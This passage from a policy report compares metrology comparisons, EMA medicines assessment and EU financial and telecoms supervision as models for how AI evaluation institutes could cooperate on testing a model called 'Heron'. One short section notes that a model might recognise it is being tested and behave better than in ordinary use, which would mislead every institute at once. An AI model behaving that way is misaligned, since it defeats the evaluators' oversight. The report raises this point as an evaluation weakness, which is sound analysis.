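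The choice of method has been controversial among metrologists too. When the acoustics committee, the CCAUV, discussed the proposed guidelines, Filliben of NIST argued strongly against the weighted mean, and another participant, Quinn, stressed that the document was only guidance. One weakness of the weighted mean is that the weights depend on the accuracy each institute claims. In the example, if R had claimed an uncertainty of 0.02 instead of 0.04, the reference value would have risen from 0.48 to 0.53. The results would have failed the consistency test even more clearly, but in a closer case an overconfident laboratory could shift the reference value without anyone noticing.

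The kilogram is an example of how metrologists handle a disagreement that lasts for years. Since 2019 its definition has rested on constants of nature instead of a metal cylinder, and laboratories use several kinds of experiment to put the definition into practice. The results did not agree well enough, so since 2021 the mass committee has used a provisional "consensus value" that everyone can work with, while continuing to compare the experiments.

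The third such comparison had ten participants, including the Bureau. They calibrated one-kilogram standards and sent them to the Bureau, which compared them under the same conditions. The two institutes with the smallest uncertainties had disagreed earlier but agreed this time. The committee had not ruled in favour of either institute while they disagreed. After they agreed, it moved the consensus value by five micrograms, with effect from March 2026. The delay was a modest disadvantage for users, because most of the uncertainty in the Bureau's own mass calibrations in 2025 came from the provisional value.

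### Why the Bureau stayed small

The member states' contribution to the Bureau totals €13.56 million in 2026, under a resolution that the CGPM adopted in 2022, and rises by 1.5% a year until 2027. The 2026 total is somewhat more than the US AI testing centre's budget and far less than the British institute's, and equals about €52,000 for each institute in the arrangement. The Bureau has four scientific departments, for physical measurement, time, chemistry and ionising radiation, and national institutes lend it staff.

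The Bureau probably stayed small mainly because the national institutes do most of the work themselves. They already had laboratories and experts when the arrangement began, and kept them. They run comparisons and pay for their own measurements, and their experts review one another's claims. As the network grew, most of the additional work therefore fell on the institutes and the regional organisations. The arrangement also needs little central enforcement, because poor results are public and other institutes review the claims that depend on them.

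The Bureau concentrates on work that is cheaper to do once or that no country could do alone. It calculates the world's reference time from atomic clocks in many countries. It takes portable quantum standards to national laboratories for comparison and calibrates equipment for institutes that lack the best standards of their own. In 2025 it carried out 77 calibrations of resistance and capacitance standards for 16 institutes.

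The members also control how fast the Bureau can grow, since they set its budget for four years at a time. In October 2026, they approved a resolution on the budget for 2028 to 2031.

The Bureau's remit has still changed. It now runs online training, and its time department supports work on a reference time scale for the Moon, which was also the subject of a CGPM resolution in October. No national institute had to give up a task, so the Bureau expanded without centralising. It has also dropped some work, and stopped making platinum-iridium kilograms in 2024, according to its progress report for 2025.

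### The review of the workload

By the mid-2010s the institutes were struggling with the workload the arrangement created. The database held almost 1,400 comparisons and more than 24,000 capabilities. Several institute directors asked for a review, and the CGPM endorsed one in 2014. A workshop in 2015 appointed a working group with members from every region and from large and small institutes. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group on the Implementation and Operation* (2016) contains its findings.

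The group decided that the total effort should not rise and should fall where possible. It wanted fewer institutes in each global comparison, typically no more than three per region when an object travels from one laboratory to the next, but it did not aim to reduce the number of comparisons for its own sake. The institutes that take part then join a regional comparison with their neighbours, which links everyone's results to the global reference value. This can save a lot of time, because an object that spends a month at each of thirty laboratories takes two and a half years to visit them all, and it has to remain stable throughout.

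The review also dealt with the rising number of capabilities. Some institutes had apparently treated the number of entries as a sign of success, which gave them a reason to divide one capability into several. The group told them not to subdivide entries artificially and to measure success by the share of their services that the entries covered. It also recommended matching the depth of each review to the risk of error, so that some claims would no longer need a second review by other regions. The chemists kept the second review because not every region had enough experts.

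Henson and Guliyeva report that the review also considered more "top-down" governance. The working group asked the joint committee of the regions and the Bureau to use its existing authority more fully, and asked the CIPM to send a member to the joint committee's meetings. The Bureau gained no authority over the institutes, but it did gain a better database, which opened in October 2019 and put the whole review process online.

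Most of the changes were in place by the end of 2018. Since the 2016 report, the number of capabilities has risen by only about a tenth, partly because institutes now register broader ones. The number of comparisons has grown by almost half, to 2,076. This is a running total, so it was bound to rise, but institutes also registered a record number of new comparisons in 2025, most of them regional or supplementary. The review seems to have moved work towards the regions and made it more efficient. It is less certain whether the review reduced the total effort, since Henson and Guliyeva describe the evaluation of the changes as largely qualitative.

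### Where the likeness to AI ends

Bich and colleagues' method requires that the travelling standard be stable and that no institute's result depend on another's. An AI evaluation can easily violate both conditions.

A steel weight's mass doesn't depend on how a scientist measures it, but a model's success rate changes with the prompt, the tools, the number of attempts and the random settings. "Heron's success rate" therefore isn't a definite quantity until the institutes have fixed all of these. The more tightly they fix them, the more closely their results should agree, but the less those results show about what Heron would do for someone who used it differently.

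Unlike a weight, a model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it does in ordinary use. Every institute would then get the same misleading result. Chi-squared would be low even though the reference value was wrong, because the consistency test detects disagreement between institutes but not an error they all share. Institutes that used the same faulty questions or the same machine judge would have a similar problem.

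Metrologists also have more time. The latest kilogram comparison began in 2024 and its result took effect in 2026, while a developer may replace a model within weeks. AI institutes have the advantage that they could all test identical copies of an open-weight model at the same time. Such a comparison would reveal little about the newest models, but it would show how far to trust each institute's results when only that institute has access to a model.

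The measurement institutes have no solution to the AI institutes' dependence on developers for access. They have never needed one, because they own their standards and can send them wherever they like.

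## The European Medicines Agency and the national medicines agencies

A company may not sell a medicine in the European Union until a public authority has seen the company's trial results and approved the medicine, so regulators don't have to ask for access to those results. For the most novel medicines, that authority is the European Commission, which decides after an opinion from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) in Amsterdam.

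The EMA has far more influence over what happens in each country than the measurement bureau has, but most of its evaluators work for other organisations. Its own staff, who numbered 1,035 in December 2025 (EMA, *Key figures in 2025*), run the procedures, databases and meetings. Most of the scientific assessment comes from a network of around 50 national authorities. Member states make more than 5,000 experts available to the agency (EMA, *Annual activity report 2025*, 2026). Under EU law, members of the agency's committees must rely on the resources of their national agencies, and governments must not give them instructions that conflict with their work for the EMA.

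### One application, step by step

The EMA advises a company with a new cancer medicine to meet the agency and the lead evaluators about seven months before it applies. By then the CHMP, the agency's main committee for human medicines, needs to have chosen a lead evaluator (the rapporteur) and a second one (the co-rapporteur). Most CHMP members come from national agencies, and those who want either role volunteer for it.

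The committee's chair chooses the evaluators. EMA's *Procedural advice on CHMP/CAT/PRAC rapporteur/co-rapporteur appointment principles, objective criteria and methodology* (2025) lists the criteria, which include the scientific competence of each candidate's team and its ability to deliver reports on time. For a new medicine, the two evaluators must come from different national delegations. Either may recruit assessors from several countries, whose agencies then share the fee.

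EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* describes how the committee uses the 210 days it has to reach an opinion. In the first 120 days, the two teams assess the company's evidence independently and each write a report. Other committee members comment, and peer reviewers check whether the reasoning in both reports is sound. Two members of the safety committee, the PRAC, examine the company's plan for managing the medicine's risks. If the rapporteurs doubt the data, they can recommend that national inspectors visit the factory or a trial site. The evaluators then meet to merge the two reports into one, with a single list of questions for the company.

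The clock stops while the company answers, usually for up to three months. The evaluators study the replies and, by day 180, the committee usually has a second list of questions. The clock stops again, for about a month. If the committee still has major objections, the company may have to answer them in person.

By day 210 the committee adopts its opinion, usually by consensus. If members can't agree, the majority decides, and the agency publishes the dissenters' names and reasons. A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination. A different rapporteur and co-rapporteur then review the disputed points without new data, and the committee gives a final opinion within 60 active days.

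In 2022 the clock-stops took more time on average than the assessments themselves, according to Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*. The average that year was about 205 days per application. The agency had a 2009 guideline on extensions but had not been applying it strictly. Once the committees began to discuss every request for more time, the average fell, reaching 159 days in 2025, which is still more than the four months that the two stops should normally take.

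The opinion goes to the Commission, which makes the binding decision, usually within 67 days according to Pink Sheet's *EU CHMP Opinions And MAA Updates*. If the Commission approves the medicine, the company can sell it in every member state. National agencies and the company keep reporting suspected side effects to a shared database, and the safety committee examines the reports. The European agency can later recommend that the Commission restrict the medicine's use or withdraw it from the market.

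### Other routes to the market

Companies must use this central procedure for medicines derived from biotechnology, gene and cell therapies, and treatments for rare diseases. They must also use it for new substances that treat cancer, diabetes, HIV, other viral diseases, neurodegenerative diseases and immune disorders. They may choose it for other new substances and for significant innovations.

National agencies approve the rest, including many generics (cheaper copies of older medicines). A company that wants to sell in one country applies there. If it already has an approval and wants to sell elsewhere, it can ask other countries to recognise that approval through mutual recognition, and they can refuse only if they see a potential serious risk to public health. If it has no approval yet and wants to sell in several countries, it can use the decentralised procedure, in which one country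 drafts the assessment and the others comment before any of them decides.

When these countries disagree, they first try to settle the matter in a coordination group of national agencies. If they fail, the EMA's CHMP gives an opinion and the Commission decides. National approval remains possible for many products, but a country can't always insist on its own view of the evidence.

### How the remit grew

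The agency opened in 1995, and EU legislators have repeatedly enlarged its remit since. The last column of the table shows whether each task came from national agencies or was one that nobody had done before.

| Date of effect | Change and legal basis | Trigger | Who consented | Effect on national agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Central procedure, compulsory for biotechnology medicines (Regulation 2309/93) | The single market; earlier joint opinions had not bound national agencies | Council of ministers, unanimously | Lost the power to approve these medicines |
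| 2000 | Assessing which products qualify as medicines for rare diseases (Regulation 141/2000) | Companies had little commercial reason to develop them | European Parliament and Council | None lost; new EU task |
| 2005 and 2008 | More compulsory classes: rare diseases and new substances for HIV, cancer, diabetes and neurodegenerative disease, then viral and immune diseases (Regulation 726/2004) | A review that the 1993 law required within six years | Parliament and Council | Lost the power to approve these medicines |
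| 2007 | Agreeing companies' plans for studies in children (Regulation 1901/2006) | Doctors often had to give children medicines tested only on adults | Parliament and Council | None lost; new EU task |
| 2008 | Central procedure compulsory for gene, cell and tissue therapies (Regulation 1394/2007) | National rules differed | Parliament and Council | Lost the power to approve them, except for some treatments made for individual hospital patients |
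| 2012 | Safety committee and stronger EU-wide safety reviews (Regulation 1235/2010) | A Commission review found weaknesses in safety monitoring | Parliament and Council | Kept daily monitoring; lost some freedom to differ over safety measures |
| 2022 | Monitoring shortages, advising in health emergencies and running expert panels on medical devices (Regulation 2022/123) | Covid-19 | Parliament and Council | Kept their national powers; the agency gained tasks |
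| About 2028 | Fewer scientific committees and closer coordination on shortages (pharmaceutical reform) | Rules about 20 years old, shortages and slow procedures | Parliament and Council | Lose seats on the abolished committees; gain powers over supply |

The Commission took over the power to approve some medicines from national agencies, but the agencies kept much of the work. A Swedish assessor who used to examine cancer medicines for Sweden could now examine them for the whole EU. That probably made the transfers easier to accept, because a national agency could give up a legal power without dismissing its scientists.

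The EMA gained its 2022 powers differently, through a law that made permanent some of the groups it had set up during the pandemic to deal with shortages and emergencies. The law also gave it a formal duty to monitor shortages of critical medicines and devices. A platform for reporting medicine shortages became fully operational in early 2025. That year, countries used a voluntary arrangement for sharing scarce medicines six times.

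The current reform moves some powers to the centre and others to national authorities. It reduces the agency's scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, according to *EU legislators reach agreement on landmark pharmaceutical package* (Al-Faruque, 2025). National agencies send members to all five, so they will have fewer seats. But national authorities will be able to require companies to supply enough of a medicine to meet patients' needs, according to *New EU legislation aims to boost critical medicine supply and cut costs* (The Brussels Times).

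The Commission proposed the reform in April 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the Council reached agreement in December 2025. Parliament gave final approval on 25 November 2026, but the texts still needed signatures and publication, according to CursDeGuvernare's *Noi norme europene pentru industria pharma*. Ropes & Gray's *Unpacking the EU Pharma Package* (2026) explains that the regulation will apply 24 months after it enters into force. The EMA has been planning for 2028, but if the texts are published after mid-December, the new rules will not apply until 2029.

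Speed was one of the Commission's aims. It originally proposed cutting the standard assessment from 210 days to 180 and its own decision from 67 days to 46, according to *New regulations for the centralised procedure* (Berntgen, 2024). Neither change would shorten the clock-stops, which depend largely on how quickly companies answer.

### Who pays, and who does the work

The EMA's budget for 2025 was €600 million, about 44 times what member states pay towards the measurement bureau in 2026. Fees and other charges to industry provided 91.4% of its income and the EU budget 8.3%. The budget rose 22% from the previous year because a new fee regulation took effect in January 2025. Most of the increase went to national agencies, whose pay for EMA work had been disputed. According to Citeline's *EMA Fees*, a European Parliament committee insisted on proper payment for them while the regulation was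 still a draft.

National agencies received €234.7 million in 2025, a third more than in 2024 and equal to 39% of the EMA's budget. Agencies are paid according to the work they do, and a few countries do much of it. Germany received €30.9 million, the Netherlands €26.4 million, Sweden €22.3 million and France €18.0 million, together about 42% of the total. Bulgaria received €61,000 and Cyprus €3,500.

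The size of a country explains only part of this. Austria earned €14.3 million and Italy €8.5 million, although Italy has more than six times as many people. An agency that builds a strong team can win a lot of work from the EMA, and the fees help pay for that team. An agency without such a team can still vote on the committee's opinions, but it relies mostly on other countries' reports to judge them.

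National agencies also have a large say in how the EMA is run. Each member state has a seat on its management board, which adopts the budget and supervises the executive director. In 2025 the board elected the head of Portugal's agency as its chair and a deputy director of the Dutch agency as vice-chair.

### Is the evaluator too close to industry?

Critics object that an agency that depends on companies' fees, and deals with the same companies year after year, may become reluctant to refuse them. The agency has little reason to be lenient for the sake of the application fee, because the company owes it whatever the result. Annual fees are a greater concern because a company pays them only for medicines that are on the market. They made up €305 million of the €544 million in fees and charges the EMA reported for 2025. Just over a thousand annual fees in the largest category averaged about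 €228,000 each.

National agencies receive a share of the annual fees, which provided €84.6 million, or 36%, of what the EMA paid them in 2025. An agency that leads the assessment of a medicine can therefore earn annual fees from it for years if it is approved, but none if it is refused.

If a medicine must go through the central procedure, however, the company has no other route to the EU market and can't choose its rapporteur. In the decentralised procedure, the company chooses which country drafts the assessment, which gives national agencies a reason to compete for applicants. The central procedure protects evaluators better from this pressure.

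Contact with companies often starts long before the application. The agency advises developers on trial design, and an expert who approved a design may later find it awkward to criticise the results. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU bodies, opened an inquiry into such contacts in 2017. Since February 2025, under the EMA's rules, an expert who coordinated the advice on a medicine should not normally become its rapporteur or co-rapporteur. The committee can make an exception if nobody else has comparable expertise, but only for one of the two posts.

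The EMA also restricts experts' financial and professional interests. Since May 2025, experts have faced a three-year cooling-off period after working as a drug company employee, a consultant or a trial investigator. They must declare their interests every year, and the agency publishes the declarations. In 2025, 934 new experts registered, and EMA staff found errors in 46 of their declarations. Fifteen of these left out recent company work listed on the expert's CV.

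Such checks miss anything that an expert leaves out of both documents. In 2025 the EMA investigated two experts over undeclared interests that were incompatible with their work for the agency. One had a financial interest and gave it up. The other was consulting for a drug company and stopped working for the agency. The EMA found neither intent nor gross negligence and took no further action.

The rules for departing staff are looser. In 2025 the EMA dealt with 13 applications to take up outside work after leaving the agency. It approved eight without conditions and four with restrictions, and one fell outside the rules. The restrictions may include a ban of six to 24 months on contacting individual staff at the agency.

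An expert's ties can also harm an applicant. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal of Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, because an expert the committee consulted was involved with a rival product. After the ruling, the agency tightened its rules for trial investigators.

None of this establishes whether fees or contacts change the agency's opinions. The agency recommended 104 new human medicines in 2025 and gave negative opinions on seven. These figures may make it look more lenient than it is, because companies often withdraw an application when they expect a refusal. Small and medium-sized companies, for example, received seven positive opinions and one negative opinion that year, and withdrew six applications. A fair test would have to compare the agency's opinions with how safe and effective the medicines later proved, and account for the weak applications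 that companies withdrew.

### Losing the British evaluators

Britain's agency, the MHRA, was one of the EMA's most active evaluators when the UK voted to leave the EU in 2016. The EMA was also based in the UK, so it had to find new evaluators and move its headquarters at the same time.

In April 2018 the EMA announced that it had reassigned more than 370 human and veterinary medicines from British agencies to new rapporteurs or co-rapporteurs from the other 27 member states, Iceland and Norway. It matched the medicines to national agencies by expertise and workload. The new evaluators were due to take over on 30 March 2019, when Britain expected to have left the EU, but Britain did not leave until January 2020.

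Moving the office from London to Amsterdam was harder. In August 2018 the EMA expected to lose about 30% of its staff. It protected its assessments and safety monitoring by suspending or cutting back other work, including developing guidelines and publishing companies' clinical data. It did not fully resume publishing the data until 2023.

The EMA recommended 84 new human medicines in 2018, 66 in 2019, the year of the move, and 97 in 2020. Brexit may not explain the low figure for 2019, because the number of recommendations depends on what companies submit. The counts also don't show whether assessments became less thorough. Still, the network kept reviewing medicines without one of its most experienced members.

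The agency had nearly three years between the referendum and the planned handover. The remaining countries also had enough trained assessors to take on the British work, and the companies' data were already available to the whole network. A sudden departure, or the loss of several large agencies at once, would have been much harder to manage. The London office is a more lasting problem because the agency's lease runs until 2039. The agency has sublet the building but could owe up to €328 million if the subtenant stopped paying.

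### Rolling review during Covid-19

The standard procedure starts when a company has a complete application. During the pandemic, the agency used rolling review for the most promising vaccines and treatments, assessing each batch of data as it arrived. Evaluators could begin with laboratory and manufacturing data while the large trials were still running. Once they had seen enough data, the company submitted a formal application, and the evaluators only had to address the remaining questions.

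The agency began its rolling review of the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine on 6 October 2020. The companies applied formally on 30 November, and the committee gave a positive opinion on 21 December. The Commission granted conditional approval the same day, which required the companies to keep supplying data from their trials. The review took 76 days, 21 of them after the application, compared with up to 210 active days and two clock-stops in an ordinary case.

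Rolling review saves time mainly by starting earlier and removing the pauses. It also makes more work for the evaluators, who have to return to the same product whenever new data arrive and may spend months on one that fails. The agency had the capacity to do this for a small number of urgent products. In 2025 it used even the ordinary accelerated procedure, which allows 150 days instead of 210, for only three of the 104 medicines it recommended.

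National agencies kept an emergency power throughout, since EU law allows a country to permit the temporary use of an unapproved medicine during an outbreak. A country that uses this power acts at its own risk and does not force the others to follow. Britain, which still followed EU medicines law until the end of 2020, used it to authorise the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine on 2 December, 19 days before the EMA's opinion. Hungary authorised Russia's Sputnik V vaccine in January 2021. The EMA began a rolling review of Sputnik V that March but never reached an opinion.

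### What AI evaluators could copy

Much of the EMA's procedure would work for AI models too. Two national institutes could assess Heron separately and exchange reports only when both had finished, so that each could notice what the other had missed. Publishing dissenting opinions would help a regulator judge how certain a finding was. Rolling review also suits AI, since evaluators could begin with early versions of a model rather than fit all their work into the last weeks before release. They would have to repeat some tests on the final version, because further training can change what a model does.

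The EMA's fee system shows how a central body can pay for experts without employing them, but a similar system in AI would carry a greater risk of dependence on the companies paying the fees. Hundreds of companies pay the EMA, whereas a few developers build most frontier models. If five of them funded an AI agency equally, losing one would cut its fee income by a fifth. A levy that developers paid whether or not a model passed would at least remove the incentive that annual fees create.

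The EMA's assessors mostly examine trials that the applicant has designed, run and paid for, under rules that inspectors can enforce. AI institutes, by contrast, usually run tests themselves, partly because no comparable rules govern developers' own testing. If such rules existed, a small institute could check a developer's evidence and repeat only the most important tests.

A medicine also stays the same after approval unless the company applies to change it. The network's procedures for such changes would be far too slow for AI models, so an AI agency would need to decide in advance which changes are large enough to require a new evaluation.

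The legal bar on selling unapproved drugs is the hardest part to copy. Every day of delay costs a drug company revenue, so it has a strong reason to answer the evaluators' questions fully. An AI developer that can release Heron without approval has no such reason, and may release it while an institute is still waiting for answers. Copying the EMA's committees and rapporteurs would not change that unless governments also made release depend on the evaluation.

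## European supervision of banks, securities markets and telecoms

The EMA was an agency from the start. European governments instead began with committees for securities (2001), telecoms (2002) and banking (2004), in which national regulators compared their work and wrote non-binding advice.

The three sectors have ended up dividing authority very differently. The European Central Bank (ECB) can now withdraw the licence of any bank in the euro area. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) supervises a few kinds of firm itself and leaves most to national authorities. In telecoms, national regulators still make the decisions, and their joint body, BEREC, mostly gives opinions and writes guidelines.

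| | ECB: large banks | ESMA: credit rating agencies | BEREC: telecoms operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | Joint teams of ECB and national staff | ESMA | National regulators |
| Who sets the method | EU rules and the ECB | EU rules and ESMA | National regulators, with BEREC's guidelines |
| Who makes the finding | The joint team | ESMA | National regulators |
| Who acts on it | ECB | ESMA | National regulators, some of whose drafts the European Commission can block |
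| Who pays | Fees from banks | Fees from rating agencies | National regulators for their own work, mainly the EU budget for BEREC's office |

### From a banking committee to the ECB

The Committee of European Banking Supervisors had no power over any bank. When banks began to fail in 2008, each government rescued its own banks, even those that did business in several countries. In 2009, an expert group led by Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, recommended that the EU turn its financial committees into authorities.

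The European Banking Authority (EBA) replaced the committee in January 2011. It drafts detailed rules for the Commission to adopt, can settle some disputes between national supervisors, and runs stress tests, which estimate whether banks would survive a severe recession. National authorities kept day-to-day supervision, and their heads held the votes on the EBA's board.

This arrangement soon proved weak. The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed the EBA's stress test in July 2011, but governments had to rescue it in October. The EBA had relied on national supervisors for much of its data, and its scenario did not include a default by Greece, whose bonds many banks held.

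Bank supervision moved to the centre because euro-area governments might have to pay for one another's banks. They had good reason to distrust one another's supervisors, who had often been slow to admit that a national bank was in trouble. In June 2012 Spain asked the other euro countries for up to €100 billion to repair its banks. That month, euro-area leaders agreed that their common rescue fund could put money directly into banks once a single supervisor existed. The law creating the supervisor followed in October 2013, and the ECB took over supervision on 4 November 2014.

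Before the handover, the ECB checked the state of the banks rather than rely on the national supervisors' assessments. It examined 130 banks together with the national authorities and found that the banks had overvalued their assets by €48 billion. Twenty-five were short of capital by a total of €25 billion, though about half of those had covered their shortfalls by the time the ECB published the results.

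The EBA, which grew out of the committee, still writes rules for the whole EU, including countries outside the euro. But the power to supervise banks went to a different institution.

### Dividing banks by size

The ECB directly supervises "significant" banks. A bank normally counts as significant if it meets any one of these conditions:

- its assets exceed €30 billion
- its assets exceed 20% of its country's GDP, unless they are below €5 billion
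- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country
- its assets exceed €5 billion and more than a fifth of its assets or liabilities are in other participating countries
- it has requested or received money from the euro area's rescue fund

A bank with €12 billion in assets would therefore be significant in a country with a GDP of €50 billion, but probably not in Germany. Under the third condition, the ECB has some banks to supervise in every country, however small the country is.

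The ECB started by supervising about 120 significant banking groups, which held more than four-fifths of the euro area's banking assets. National supervisors kept about 3,500 smaller banks. By 2025 there were about 115 significant groups and fewer than 2,000 smaller banks, mainly because many small banks had merged.

The €30 billion threshold was as much a political compromise as a technical one. Germany wanted to keep most of its several hundred savings banks under national supervision, and nearly all of them fell below it. A bank that drops below the threshold normally has to stay there for three consecutive years before the ECB returns it to national supervision, so that banks near the threshold don't change supervisor every year.

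The ECB also has power over the smaller banks that national authorities supervise. It can instruct those authorities on how to supervise them, and can take over the supervision of any one bank if it thinks this necessary for consistent standards. It also grants and withdraws licences for banks of every size. A German development bank, the Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, argued in court that it posed so little risk that Germany should supervise it despite its size. It lost its final appeal in 2019. The EU courts held that the ECB has exclusive competence for the tasks in the 2013 law and that national authorities help it carry them out for the smaller banks.

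The law also divided authority by subject, leaving anti-money-laundering supervision to national authorities. This caused more trouble than the size threshold. In February 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, Latvia's third-largest bank, of institutionalised money laundering. Depositors withdrew their money, and within two weeks the ECB declared that the bank was failing or likely to fail. The ECB supervised ABLV but had no power to investigate money laundering. The EU has since created a separate anti-money-laundering authority, which has taken over the EBA's work in this area and is due to supervise up to 40 high-risk, cross-border firms directly from 2028.

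### How a joint supervisory team works

Each significant bank has a joint supervisory team of ECB staff and supervisors from the countries where the bank operates. An ECB official, usually from a country other than the bank's own, coordinates the team. The ECB rotates coordinators every few years so that they do not grow too close to the bank. National sub-coordinators direct their own colleagues' part of the work. An Italian supervisor may therefore continue for years to supervise the same Italian bank as before the reform, but report to a coordinator from Finland.

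The team's main task is an annual review, in which it collects the bank's figures, questions its managers and scores its business model, governance, and risks to capital and liquidity. Other ECB staff compare the scores across banks to spot lenient teams. The team then proposes how much capital the bank must hold beyond the legal minimum, and the bank can comment. The draft decision goes to a Supervisory Board where every national supervisor has a seat. The decision is adopted unless the ECB's Governing Council objects within ten working days.

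For on-site inspections, the ECB appoints a separate head of mission who works independently of the joint team. Banks pay the ECB more than €600 million a year for its supervision, on top of what they pay their national supervisors.

As in medicines regulation, national experts kept much of their work when the national authorities that employed them lost the power to decide. But the ECB also hired a large supervisory staff, and it employs the coordinator of each joint team.

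### The legal limit on EU agencies

Governments chose the ECB over the EBA partly because of a 1958 Court of Justice ruling. In the 1950s the High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, left the running of a scrap metal subsidy scheme to two bodies under Belgian private law. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levy it had to pay. The Court ruled that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, which a court can review against objective criteria. Delegating a wide discretion that amounts to making policy would upset the balance the treaties set between the institutions.

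Lawyers extended this rule, the Meroni doctrine, to EU agencies. An agency can safely check whether a firm has met a list of conditions, but its legal authority is less secure if it has to weigh financial stability against the cost of closing a bank. The doctrine is also one reason the EMA gives opinions on medicines while the Commission makes the decisions.

The ECB does not have this problem, because the treaties created it and allow governments to give it specific supervisory tasks by unanimous agreement. It was therefore the only existing body that could take over banking supervision without a treaty change or serious legal risk.

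The Court relaxed the doctrine in January 2014, in case C-270/12. The dispute concerned short selling, in which an investor sells borrowed shares hoping to buy them back for less. A 2012 law allowed ESMA to restrict or ban the practice in any member state in an emergency. The UK argued that this gave ESMA too much discretion, since it had to judge for itself what counted as a threat to the markets.

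The Court disagreed and upheld the power. ESMA could act only if markets or financial stability faced a threat with cross-border effects and national authorities had failed to deal with it adequately. It had to consult other bodies first, and its measures lapsed within three months unless it renewed them. The Court found these limits precise enough for judges to review. It also noted that, unlike the bodies in *Meroni*, ESMA was an EU body created by the legislature, and that the treaties now expressly allow court challenges to agencies' acts.

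Legislators can therefore give an agency binding powers that involve some judgement, if they define the conditions closely. ESMA has used its power over short selling sparingly. In March 2020, as markets fell at the start of the pandemic, it halved the threshold at which investors had to report short positions to regulators, from 0.2% of a company's shares to 0.1%. It left bans on short selling to the national authorities.

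The doctrine still applies. In 2024 the Court held that the EU agency for failing banks' plan to wind up Banco Popular, a Spanish bank, became legally binding only once the Commission had endorsed it. One reason was that the plan involved the kind of discretion that agencies may not exercise under *Meroni*.

### ESMA's gradual growth

ESMA replaced the securities committee in January 2011. That July it became the sole EU supervisor of credit rating agencies, the firms that grade how likely borrowers are to repay. The EU had barely regulated these agencies before the financial crisis, when mortgage securities they had graded highly collapsed. A 2009 law had put national authorities in charge, but they had hardly begun supervising the agencies when ESMA took over. Another of ESMA's early tasks was to supervise trade repositories, databases of derivatives contracts. EU law had only just created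 the duty to report contracts to them.

National authorities did not have to give up much in either case. The rating agencies' business also crosses borders, since investors everywhere use the same ratings. ESMA's early growth was therefore mostly expansion, with a little centralisation.

In September 2017 the Commission proposed giving ESMA more power. ESMA would have approved some prospectuses (the documents a company publishes when it sells securities) and supervised certain investment funds, critical benchmarks such as the Euribor interest rate, and firms that report trading data. An independent executive board would have taken over part of the national regulators' role in running ESMA, and the financial industry would have paid more of its costs. National governments removed most of this. The law of 2019 gave ESMA supervision of critical benchmarks and the larger data-reporting firms,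 but left prospectuses and funds with national authorities and dropped the executive board.

The Commission returned to the subject on 4 December 2025 with a package of three bills that would move supervision of major stock exchanges and other market infrastructure to ESMA, along with supervision of all crypto-asset service providers. According to Mondaq's *The Market Integration Package*, EU stock markets were worth about 73% of GDP in 2024, against 270% in the United States, and the Commission partly blamed piecemeal reforms for persistent barriers between countries.

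At least twelve governments wanted safeguards for national powers, and three more had reservations, according to Eunews' *Financial markets* (2026). Together they were more than half the EU's members. On 9 October 2026 finance ministers nevertheless agreed on a narrower version, with Belgium abstaining. ESMA would supervise the most significant central securities depositories (which hold and transfer securities), central counterparties (which stand between buyers and sellers in case one defaults) and cross-border trading venues. It would immediately take over supervision of only the most significant cross-border crypto firms.

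The Brussels Times' *EU targets financial overhaul to unify markets and reshape savings into investment* describes how the ministers divided control of ESMA. A full-time executive board, with a chair and five independent members, would make decisions about the firms ESMA supervises directly. The national authorities would keep a separate board in charge of regulation, strategy and the budget. The Commission would have to review the criteria for trading venues after two years, so the division of powers between ESMA and the national authorities could soon change again.

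Governments have therefore accepted a form of the executive board they refused in 2019. Whether the deal as a whole strengthens the centre depends on what it is compared with. Euronews' *EU countries agree to shift major financial market oversight to ESMA* (2026) compared it with existing law, while Eunews' headline on the same day said that ministers had curbed ESMA's powers, which is true compared with the Commission's plan. The Commission deeply regretted the compromise, and the ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, shared its concerns about scope and governance.

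None of this is law yet. Negotiations could begin only after the European Parliament had settled its position. In November a group led by Euronext, which runs stock exchanges in several countries, was still pressing for stronger powers for ESMA and a transition of no more than a year (Srinivasan, 2026, *Euronext-led industry group urges stronger ESMA powers in EU supervision reform*).

### Telecoms regulators keep their powers

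The Commission tried to create a European telecoms authority before the financial crisis could help its case. It had brought the national regulators together in the European Regulators Group in 2002. The European Commission (2007) complained that they still applied EU rules inconsistently, and that this distorted competition and made it harder for operators to work across borders.

The European Commission's proposed solution was a European Electronic Communications Market Authority. According to the Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2007)699* (2007), the heads of the national regulators would have sat on the authority's board, but its job would have been to advise the Commission, which also wanted a veto over more national decisions. The authority would also have absorbed the EU's network security agency.

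National regulators, governments and the Parliament all opposed the plan. Ministers rejected it on 27 November 2008, according to the blogger sutherla's *EU Shelves Telecom Super-Regulator* (2008). The 2009 compromise was BEREC, the Body of European Regulators for Electronic Communications, which consists of the national regulators and has no legal personality. The small office in Riga that supports it does have legal personality.

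BEREC's influence is clearest when a national regulator wants to impose duties on a dominant operator, such as letting rivals use its cables. The regulator first sends its draft to the Commission. If the Commission has serious doubts, BEREC gives an opinion. The Commission can block the regulator's definition of the market or its finding of dominance, but on most of the duties it can only make a recommendation. The regulator makes the final decision and must explain any departure from the advice.

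In 2016 the Commission proposed to turn BEREC into a full agency. Governments and the Parliament again refused and kept the regulators' body separate from its office, but they gave BEREC more tasks, including writing guidelines on how to apply the new telecoms code. The Commission's *Evaluation of BEREC and the BEREC Office* (2026) finds BEREC generally successful, but notes that eleven sets of guidelines have not created a single market because none is binding. It also notes that BEREC often relies on the larger regulators to lead its working groups.

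In January 2026 the Commission tried again with its proposal for a Digital Networks Act. BEREC would keep its name and its board of national regulators. Most of the important changes are to its office, which would become the Office for Digital Networks. The office would prepare an EU plan for protecting digital infrastructure and a report on the single market, and its staff could chair BEREC's working groups, a job now reserved for national experts. The Commission would gain a veto over decisions on staff and money. BEREC's board would decide by a simple majority of its members instead of two-thirds, so a decision would need the votes of 14 of the 27 regulators instead of 18.

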